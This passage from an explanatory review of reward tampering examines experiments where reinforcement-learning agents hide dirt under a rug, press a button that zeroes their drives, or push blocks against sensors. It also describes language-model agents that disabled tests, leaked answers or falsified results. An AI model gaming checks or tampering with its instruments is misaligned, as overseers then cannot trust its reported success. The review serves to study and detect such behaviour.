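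But the program that applies the penalty has to detect every use of the rug, so it is a second instrument that picks up what the sensor missed, like a switch on the back of the vacuum. If a designer had such an instrument, the original problem would be largely solved.

The two agents' training also differed in ways other than the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true score fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. So the penalty may have stopped the cheating while the demonstrations taught the agent to clean. Training one agent with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations would settle this.

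Both agents trained on a single layout, and some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The floor starts with 20 cells that look clean, so the first agent's final score of 23 is a gain of 3, but the paper reports a gain of 2. The paper describes the second agent as leaving no abandoned dirt, but it also reports a cost of 1 with no rug used, which means the robot was still holding dirt when the episode ended. The paper also proposes a strict cap on the cost, which would guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for a given sensor score, but doesn't test one.

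### A button that satisfies the agent

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) has much better controls and a more surprising result. An agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three artificial needs: to see new things, pick things up and open doors. These needs grow over time, and the agent earns a reward for relieving them, which helps it learn the task. In half of the experiment, the agent also has an action that sets all its needs to zero.

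| DoorKey task, 20 runs each, same random starts | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward plus needs | 20 |
| Task reward plus needs, with reset action | 1 |

Across four settings of this task, agents solved it in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a follow-up that used rewards found by an automatic search, reports success in 4 of 20 runs with a reset action and 20 of 20 without one.

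Yet the reset action earns little reward. Each need starts at 0.5, and the total drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75. The agent is rewarded at each step for the fall in drive. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so pressing reset can never earn more than 0.75. Solving the task quickly earns nearly 1 in addition to any reward for reducing drive. In a check of 200 layouts, a policy that pressed reset once or twice and then solved the task earned at least 1.46 on every layout.

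The agents weren't maximising their reward. Their final behaviour was almost as varied as random choice, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper.

Penalising each press restored learning. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with 0.1 all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep pressing at 0.1, which was one of the 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that failed. Like the penalty on the rug, this penalty requires the program to recognise the forbidden action.

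In the real episodes, an agent that scores badly and often touches its own instrument may be a poor learner that touches everything, rather than an exploiter. Long failed episodes make the two harder to tell apart because they give the agent more time to press. Metoyer's agents all pressed more than five times an episode, and a random agent would have pressed about 91 times in a full-length one.

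### Measurements made by software

Research on language models has also addressed this problem. In 2023, Roger and colleagues published text-based benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering. Each example includes several measurements, and a detector has to judge whether they all look good because the outcome was good or because something falsified them. The researchers constructed the examples themselves instead of collecting them from an agent with an incentive to tamper, so the benchmarks test detectors but can't show when tampering arises.

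Recent language-model agents have exploited software instruments such as tests and scorers. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which agents disabled checks, leaked the correct answers or falsified intermediate results. It also warns that when agents rewrite their own supporting code, a disabled check can carry over into every later version. Agents can read and edit these instruments directly because they are files and programs. A robot can't edit a physical sensor such as its bumper this way, so it usually has to find a flaw by chance while moving around.

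### How close the experiments come to the recorded episodes

| Recorded episode | Closest experiment | What it reproduces | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum with no rear bumper | Traffic reward limited to the merge (Pan and colleagues) | An accurate instrument that covers only part of the system | Collisions, and a robot that steers by the same sensors |
| Gripper that appeared to grasp | Rug over dirt (*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*) | Something blocks the view, and the score treats it as success | A human judge and a camera with poor depth |
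| Block pressed against a wall sensor | Movable reward blocks (Uesato and colleagues) | Handling an object falsifies a reading | A bug that nobody knew about |
| Aircraft force that overflowed | Ant with a force bonus (Opryshko and colleagues) | Only extreme force triggers the false reward | A real fault in the simulator's arithmetic |
| MuJoCo forces that read zero | None | | |

The REALab comparison is the strongest evidence that being able to influence a reading can by itself make a competent agent ignore its task. But none of the experiments can show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers chose the flaws and usually made them easy to find. A bucket takes up one cell and the reset is one of seven actions, whereas Feldt's evolved programs had to find a force that no sensible pilot would use. All the experiments also ran in simulation.
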